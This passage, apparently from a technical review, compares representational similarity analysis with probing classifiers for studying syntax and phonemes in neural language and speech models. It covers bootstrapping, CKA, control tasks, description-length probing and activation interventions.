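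Bootstrapping also helps to compare two networks. The analyst calculates both networks' scores on each bootstrap sample and examines how much the difference varies. This is more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because a sample with unusually easy sentences will often raise both scores.

In experiments with people, a result could depend on the participants as well as the items. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt and colleagues (2023) developed a method that resamples both at once, so that the conclusions can extend to new people and new items. The method also uses cross-validation for models with adjustable parameters.

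Schütt and colleagues tested their methods on data with known answers, including simulations with deep networks and resampled brain recordings. In some simulations, two models predicted different geometries but matched the true one equally well on average. A valid test at the 5% level should report a difference between such models no more than 5% of the time. They concluded that their methods are valid. A permutation test can't determine whether two models match equally well, because both can match far better than chance and still differ in how well they match.

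In studies of language models, separate training runs from different random starts play the role of participants. The study of artificial-language learning trained ten copies of a model that predicted the next word and ten of a model that judged grammaticality. Within each type, the copies had similar internal geometries, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.78. The next-word model significantly matched the brain data in all ten runs, but the grammaticality model did so in only four. A single run of the grammaticality model could easily have shown either a significant match or none.

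Bootstrapping over the sentences would take little computation for Chrupała and Alishahi's treebank scores, since it reuses the existing distances. Estimating the variation between training runs would require retraining BERT several times, but the untrained controls could be repeated with new random weights without much computation. Nili and colleagues set a minimum of 12 participants for their preferred test, which gives a rough idea of how many runs a comparable test of networks would need.

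### Whitened distances and centred kernel alignment

The overlap between pairs also affects how a score should weight them. If every activation vector contains random noise, the noise in one sentence's vector affects all of that sentence's distances. Under simple assumptions (equal, independent noise and no real differences between items), the errors in two squared distances correlate at 0.25 if the distances share an item and are uncorrelated otherwise. An ordinary RSA score doesn't account for these correlations and treats every matrix entry as separate evidence.

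A whitened comparison gives less weight to what the entries have in common. If **d**₁ and **d**₂ list the squared distances from two systems and **V** contains the expected covariances between their errors, the score is

**d**₁ᵀ **V**⁻¹ **d**₂ / √(**d**₁ᵀ **V**⁻¹ **d**₁ × **d**₂ᵀ **V**⁻¹ **d**₂).

This differs from whitening the activations, because it reweights the entries of the distance matrix rather than the directions in which the vectors vary.

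For squared Euclidean distances and the simple noise just described, the whitened score is identical to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that researchers often use to compare neural networks with each other. CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. The analyst subtracts the average vector from all the activation vectors, takes the dot product of every pair to get a matrix **K**, and does the same for the other system to get **L**. Then

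CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²).

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike RSA, it includes the diagonal entries, which show how far each item is from the average.

In the example of the questions, CKA gives 0.71 for the original activations and 0.01 after the stretching. Plain RSA approaches these values in a large set, so CKA removes the misleading negative score. But CKA is just as sensitive to stretching as plain RSA, and a few dominant coordinates can also determine its score.

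Choosing among such measures is partly a matter of judgement. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different similarity measures within RSA pick out different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing determines which of them is relevant. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* instead uses a measure for vision that is intended to capture the similarity that matters for a task.

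### What a score implies about decoding

A complete matrix of squared Euclidean distances contains everything needed to work out what a linear probe could learn from the same items. The distances determine the matrix **K** exactly:

K_ij = −½ (D_ij − average of row *i* − average of column *j* + overall average).

A linear regression with the usual penalty on large weights can calculate its predictions from **K** without the individual coordinates. If two networks have identical distance matrices, the regression can therefore decode every property equally well from both. This doesn't extend to networks whose matrices are only highly correlated, as in the example of the network without a coordinate for questions.

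For a single numerical property, there is a guarantee in one direction. Let **y** list the property's values for the items, with their average subtracted, and compare the activations with **y** by CKA. An unpenalised linear regression that predicts the property from the activations then has an R² on those items of at least the CKA score:

CKA = **y**ᵀ**K****y** / (‖**K**‖ **y**ᵀ**y**) ≤ R².

Here ‖**K**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The inequality holds because **y**ᵀ**Ky** is at most the largest eigenvalue of **K** (the largest variance along any direction) times the part of **y**ᵀ**y** that the regression explains, and that eigenvalue is at most ‖**K**‖. So if the CKA score is 0.71, the regression must explain at least 71% of the variance on those items. If the score is 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is only 1%, although the regression still explains 100% in the stretched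 example.

The guarantee applies only to the items in the analysis. A regression with more coordinates than items can usually fit any property perfectly, even random numbers, so a high R² doesn't mean that the probe would work on new sentences. The guarantee also doesn't apply to whole syntax trees, which can't be reduced to a single number.

CKA can similarly be interpreted as measuring how closely the predictions of simple probes on two networks agree, averaged over all possible properties. Suppose the property is a random number for each item, and a probe's weights are the sum of the activation vectors, each multiplied by its item's number. The probe's predictions are **Kz** for one network and **Lz** for the other, where **z** lists the random numbers. Averaged over many random properties, the dot product of the two sets of predictions is Σ_ij K_ij L_ij, the numerator of CKA. High-variance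 directions count most in this average. Syntax is only a small part of it, so two networks could have a high CKA and still differ in how much syntax a probe can extract.

If noise in the data is equally strong in every direction and for every item, the distance between two patterns also determines how well an ideal observer could tell them apart. Nili and colleagues offered a dissimilarity based on this idea, the linear-discriminant *t* value, which measures how reliably a linear classifier separates two items. It is less suited to language models, because their activations usually don't vary between runs on the same input.

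### Comparing shapes

Two distance matrices can also correlate strongly when the items lie on quite different shapes. *The topology of representational geometry* gives the example of 1,000 points on the surface of a torus (a hollow doughnut) and the same points flattened into a ring. The two distance matrices have a Spearman correlation of 0.986. Position on the torus depends on two independent angles, one around the hole and one around the tube, but the flat ring preserves only the loop around the hole.

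As in the earlier example of the missing coordinate, flattening the torus barely lowers the correlation, because the lost height contributes little to most of the distances.

The paper proposes analysing the shapes with persistent homology. The method connects all points within some radius of each other, then gradually increases the radius. At first every point is separate. As the radius grows, clusters merge, and points arranged in a circle form a loop that eventually fills in. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably belong to the underlying shape, and short-lived ones are probably noise. A torus has two lasting loops and a ring has one, so this method can distinguish them if there are enough points.

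It's unclear how useful this would be for syntax, since linguistic theory makes no obvious prediction about loops in a space of sentences. Topological RSA, a related method for brain data, transforms the distances to emphasise which items are near each other, then compares the resulting matrices. In *The topology of representational geometry*, it recovered known shapes better than ordinary RSA in simulations, but in an fMRI study of vision it was no better at finding patterns that were consistent across people.

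## The case for similarity analysis over probing classifiers, and the replies

RSA has weaknesses, but researchers who adopted it for language usually wanted to do something they thought probes couldn't. Chrupała and Alishahi wanted to compare activations with whole trees, and Lepori and McCoy wanted to rank one grammatical factor against another. RSA also appeals to researchers who worry that a trained probe might learn the grammar itself rather than find it in the network, or pick up a property that hardly affects how the network arranges its sentence representations. Probes have since improved, and some of these reasons are now weaker.

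### Whole trees

RSA needs only a similarity score for each pair of trees, whereas a probe for whole trees seemed to require a parser. Edge probing avoids the parser by splitting the tree into labelled pieces. Voita and Titov (2020) describe the procedure in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The classifier receives the activation vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, combines the vectors within each stretch, and predicts a label. Given *I* and *sure* from *I am not sure how reliable that is*, for example, it should predict that *I* is the subject. But the researcher picks these two words because the annotated tree links them, so the classifier only labels the tree and never has to discover its shape.

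The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, does recover the shape. Its learned transformation is a matrix **B**, which gives the squared distance between two words as

d(i, j)² = ‖**B**(**h**_i − **h**_j)‖².

Training fits these squared distances to the number of links between the words. A standard algorithm then builds a tree for a new sentence, without further training, by connecting all the words using the links with the smallest total distance.

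The words of any tree can be placed so that the squared distance between two words exactly equals the number of links between them. Each link gets its own axis, and each word has a 1 on the axis of every link between it and the root, and a 0 on the others. In *I prefer a morning flight*, the root *prefer* is at (0, 0, 0, 0), *I* at (1, 0, 0, 0), *flight* at (0, 1, 0, 0), *a* at (0, 1, 1, 0) and *morning* at (0, 1, 0, 1). The squared distance between *I* and *a* is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, and they are three links apart in the tree.

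On the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Manning recovered about 80% of the syntactic links between words from BERT's vectors, ignoring the direction of the links. An untrained LSTM reading pretrained word vectors gave about 60%, and linking each word to the next gave nearly half. BERT's training made a clear difference, although much of the score comes from the words and their order.

The structural probe largely answers the objection that probes can't handle trees. It closely resembles RSA because both compare distances between activations with distances in a linguistic structure, but only the probe learns which directions in activation space to include. It can therefore find syntax that accounts for little of the variance. Analysts can also use its trees to see which constructions it gets wrong, which they can't do with a single correlation over two million pairs.

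RSA still works with a wider range of structures. The structural probe described here ignores the labels on the links and needs a structure whose parts correspond to individual words. RSA can use phrase labels, or AMR graphs whose nodes don't correspond to individual words, as long as the analyst can compare two such structures.

### Could the probe have learned the grammar?

Edge probing and the structural probe both train on annotated sentences. The structural probe learns a matrix **B**, which for BERT-large has more than a million weights if it is square. With that many weights, the probe could learn some of the grammar from the annotations instead of detecting it in BERT. Plain RSA has no trained weights, so it can't memorise the annotations.

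*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so *flight* might always be tagged "adverb". The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

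They also made a control task for finding each word's head in the dependency tree, in which a given word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
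| Part of speech | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Head | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

Adding 1,000 hidden units to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of this capacity to memorise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs or units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, got most of the random tags right.

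Selectivity can also change how researchers interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) also measures the selectivity of part-of-speech probes.

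### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that finds grammar and one that learns the task. They defined the goal of probing as measuring the information that a vector R gives about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Because a probe may miss some of the information in the vectors but can't use more than they contain, every probe gives a lower bound on that information. The best probe gives the closest bound, however complex it is. On this view, it makes little sense to choose a probe because it is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues added that memorising words is part of knowing a language.

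Pimentel and colleagues pointed out an awkward consequence of their own definition. Different sentences almost always get different vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its vectors. The vectors must then contain exactly as much information about the syntax as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network, as long as its vectors also differ from sentence to sentence. If probing measures the amount of information, the result is known before the experiment starts. They concluded that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they did not propose a measure.

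In their experiments, uncertainty about English dependency labels fell from 4.48 bits to 0.45 with multilingual BERT and to 1.00 with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's advantage was about 12% of the original uncertainty, the largest among the eleven languages tested. On parts of speech, BERT did worse than fastText in six of the eleven languages, because the probes had failed to extract everything from the data they had. In theory, BERT's vectors can't carry less information than fastText's, since they also identify the word.

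Voita and Titov offered a way to measure ease of extraction. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block using a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and blocks that end at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

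L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1 | their vectors),

where p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A correct label costs only 0.015 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 99%, but a whole bit if the probe gave it 50%. The total is short only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 in the table is ELMo's word vectors before they contain any context.

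| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried at this layer, eight gave this misleading result when measured by accuracy, and none did when measured by code length, the number of bits needed.

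Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. With edge probing for phrase labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer reached 86.4% accuracy when ELMo was trained and 77.6% when its layers above the word vectors were random. The corresponding code lengths were 570 and 1,081 kilobits. This answers much of the worry that probes learn the task themselves, because a probe that has to learn a lot gets a worse score.

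*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. Judged by selectivity, it would be the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

### The choices that replace training

A fixed formula can't memorise thousands of tags, so plain RSA has an advantage here. But the analyst still has to choose a layer, a distance, a correlation and a measure of similarity between trees. Two values of λ, 24 layers, three distances and two correlations give 288 possible scores for the same network and sentences. In Chrupala and Alishahi's experiment, trained BERT's score ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the layer and λ alone. An analyst who tries many combinations and reports the best is fitting the method to the data by hand. The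 danger is smaller than when training a million weights, and choosing the settings on separate sentences would largely remove it.

Choosing a distance also means making an assumption about the network. Euclidean distance gives every coordinate the same weight, whereas a probe learns its weights from examples. Fixing the weights prevents overfitting, but there is no particular reason to think equal weights are right for syntax.

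RSA-regress lacks this advantage because it fits about 40,000 weights to annotated trees. Chrupała and Alishahi presented it as a way to answer the same sort of questions as a probe, and it needs similar controls. They compared it with untrained networks but ran no control task. A useful control task might use the first word of each sentence to determine its random tree, so that the regression had something to memorise. Giving each sentence its own random tree would not be useful, because the test sentences don't occur in training and memorising trees wouldn't help.

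### The whole geometry or a single direction

A probe can predict a property that has little effect on the geometry of the representations. In the arithmetic experiment, a probe predicted depth from the value encoder with a correlation of 0.70, while the RSA score for depth was 0.05. A simple probe shows why the two scores can differ so much. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used mass-mean probing, which takes the difference **θ** between the average activation vectors of two classes. After centring the vectors, the probe classifies a sentence with activation vector **h** by the sign of **θ** · **h**, which depends only on the component of **h** along **θ**.

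The probe's accuracy depends only on how the vectors vary along the direction **θ**, but an RSA score for the same two classes also depends on how the vectors vary in every other direction.

Which measure is better depends on how the representations are used. If a search engine ranks documents by the cosine similarity of their vectors, the whole geometry determines the results, so an RSA score for topic or syntax is directly relevant. The network's own layers, however, multiply the activations by learned weights, so they can amplify a direction with little variance, much as a linear probe can. Pimentel and colleagues thought the main attraction of simple probes was that they may reveal whether information is in a form that later components can easily use. A simple probe is usually the better choice for studying what information is available to the rest of the network.

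Li and Kim, for example, probed 25 newer language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the probe on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of grammatical contrasts. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

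Li and Kim also trained probes on one grammatical phenomenon and tested them on others, for example training on one kind of agreement error and testing on misplaced words like *ever*. Success on an unfamiliar phenomenon is hard to explain by memorisation. To check that the probes weren't just detecting improbable sentences, they trained some on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model. Plain RSA can't be used to test transfer between phenomena, because it doesn't learn a rule that could be applied to new sentences.

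### Ranking one factor against another

Lepori and McCoy argued that RSA can rank factors where probes can't. A verb's vector may contain some information about every word in the sentence, so a probe might find both the subject and the other noun without showing which has more influence. They supported this with an experiment in which probes failed.

The probe was a logistic regression, a linear classifier. Its input was BERT's vector for the verb joined end to end with the GloVe vector for another word in the sentence, and it was trained to predict whether that word was the verb's subject. *The doctors by the cars are ugly* has six words besides the verb, and only one is the subject, so always answering "no" is right 83% of the time. The classifier scored 83.2% and found only 0.3% of the subjects. For sentences with relative clauses it scored 86.6%, where always answering "no" gives 87%.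 Classifiers for the other noun, and for the antecedents of pronouns, did no better than this baseline either.

But this test was unfair to probes. If **g** is the GloVe vector and **v** is the verb's vector, a linear classifier calculates

score = **w** · **g** + **u** · **v** + *b*.

The scores of two nouns in the same sentence differ by **w** · (**g**₁ − **g**₂), because the verb's vector cancels out. If the classifier ranks *doctors* above *cars* in one sentence, it therefore does so in every sentence. Lepori and McCoy's grammar allowed any noun in either position, so it produced both *The doctors by the cars are ugly* and *The cars by the doctors are ugly*. The classifier must rank the subject first in one of these and second in the other, even if BERT's vector for *are* identifies the subject perfectly.

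The low accuracy is therefore unsurprising. Suppose the classifier ignores the verb's vector and correctly rejects everything except the nouns. Across the two sentences, it then gets 10 of 12 decisions right (83%), whether it accepts both nouns, neither, or only *doctors*. The classifier could still use the verb's vector to raise or lower all the scores in a sentence together, but this would get at most 11 of the 12 decisions right.

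A fair probe has to let the two vectors interact. The bilinear probe that Hewitt and Liang used to predict heads does this by multiplying them. Here the score would be **g**ᵀ**A****v**, where **A** is a learned matrix. A one-dimensional example shows why multiplying helps. Let *doctors* be 1 and *cars* be −1, and suppose the verb's vector is the number assigned to its subject.

| Subject | Word to classify | Sum, g + v | Product, g × v |
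|---|---|---|---|
| doctors (v = 1) | doctors | 2 | 1 |
| doctors (v = 1) | cars | 0 | −1 |
| cars (v = −1) | doctors | 0 | −1 |
| cars (v = −1) | cars | −2 | 1 |

The product is positive only for the subject, while the sum ranks *doctors* first in both sentences. In the real experiment, **A** would have 230,400 weights to fit from only about 1,500 training sentences, so it would need strong restrictions. An alternative is to fit two regressions from the verb's vector, one predicting the subject's GloVe vector and one the other noun's, and compare their errors on new sentences. This would rank the two nouns directly.

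Lepori and McCoy acknowledged that description-length probing is better suited to such comparisons than ordinary probing, and left the relationship between it and RSA to future work. Their RSA results, which required no training, still favour the subject by small margins. But the failed classifiers are not evidence that RSA can do something probes can't.

### Both methods on the same speech networks

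Chrupała and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their study of phonemes. They analysed a Transformer and a recurrent network that both transcribe speech, and a second recurrent network that matches spoken captions with pictures. The Transformer transcribed speech much more accurately, with a word error rate of 2.6% on clean recordings, compared with 24.4% for the first recurrent network on its own data.

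For single moments, the probe had to name the current phoneme, and RSA compared the activations with whether two moments had the same phoneme. For whole utterances, the probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in the recording. RSA compared the pooled activations with the similarity of the phoneme sequences:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sequence).

*Cat* and *cut*, for example, differ in one of three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67. The table shows how well each method separated trained from untrained networks.

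| Method | Transformer | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, single moments | Clearly | Weakly |
| RSA, single moments | Poorly | Poorly |
| Probe, whole utterances | Clearly | Clearly |
| RSA, whole utterances | Clearly | Clearly |

The choice between single moments and whole utterances mattered more than the choice between probes and RSA. Chrupała and colleagues attributed part of this pattern to the way untrained networks behave. In an untrained recurrent network, traces of earlier sounds help the single-moment probe, but averaging the activations over an utterance brings them close to zero and removes most of the useful information. In an untrained Transformer, the activation at each moment already mixes information from the whole recording, so the single-moment probe gains nothing from the deeper layers.

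They also tried a weighted average with trained weights, which gives even RSA some parameters to fit. The results were more erratic than with a plain average. For the network trained on pictures, they checked whether captions had similar activations only because their pictures were similar. After they controlled for the pictures, the activations still helped predict the similarity of the phoneme sequences.

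They advised using pooled activations alongside the usual single-moment probe. The two pooled methods measured slightly different things, since the probe ignored the order of the phonemes and RSA took it into account. It is reassuring that the two methods agreed on the effect of training, but their scores aren't interchangeable.

### Encoding and use

A network may encode a property without using it. Similarity analysis and probing classifiers both analyse activations without altering them, so neither can show that the property affects what the network does next.

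Researchers sometimes approach this question by comparing a probe with the model's own answers. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3 models in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, using a task about rhetorical parallels in sermons. The task was to rank phrases by how closely they paralleled a given phrase. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a probe scored 0.93, while the models scored 0.17 to 0.18 when prompted for an answer.

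The models seem to have encoded the parallels without being able to identify them when prompted. However, parallel phrases are usually close together, and a ranking based only on their distance in the text scored 0.98, so the probe may have relied on position. The prompts listed the phrases in random order to remove this cue, so the gap between the probing and prompting results may have little to do with rhetoric. McGovern and colleagues acknowledged that proximity dominated the results.

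Li and Kim made a similar comparison for grammar. Using pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they measured how often the probe scored the grammatical one higher and how often the model gave it a higher probability. The probe did worse than the probabilities in small models, by up to 13.4 points, and better in some larger ones, by up to 6.9 points. A large model can evidently encode some grammatical distinctions more clearly than its probabilities reflect them.

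An intervention tests directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by changing the activations and observing the output. Suppose a probe has found a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. The researcher gives the model *The doctor by the cars*, shifts the activations along that direction towards the plural, and checks whether *are* becomes more likely than *is*. If it does, and a random shift of the same size doesn't have this effect, the model probably uses that direction to choose the verb.

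Probes have a practical advantage here because they supply a direction along which researchers can change a model's activations. Researchers already use mass-mean directions to steer models' behaviour, as Li and Kim note. An RSA score provides no such direction, but researchers can use it to choose which layers or attention heads to test. Li and Webb used it this way before swapping the activations for the two roles in their networks.

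Interventions can mislead too. Shifting activations may change other information along with the intended property, or produce activations unlike any the network normally has. If the output doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Whole trees are harder to manipulate than grammatical number, because changing a tree usually involves several words. In *The guest saw the host with a telescope*, a researcher could adjust the word vectors until a structural probe attached *with a telescope* to *host* instead of *saw*. If the model then answered that the host had the telescope, that would be evidence that it uses the structure the probe found.
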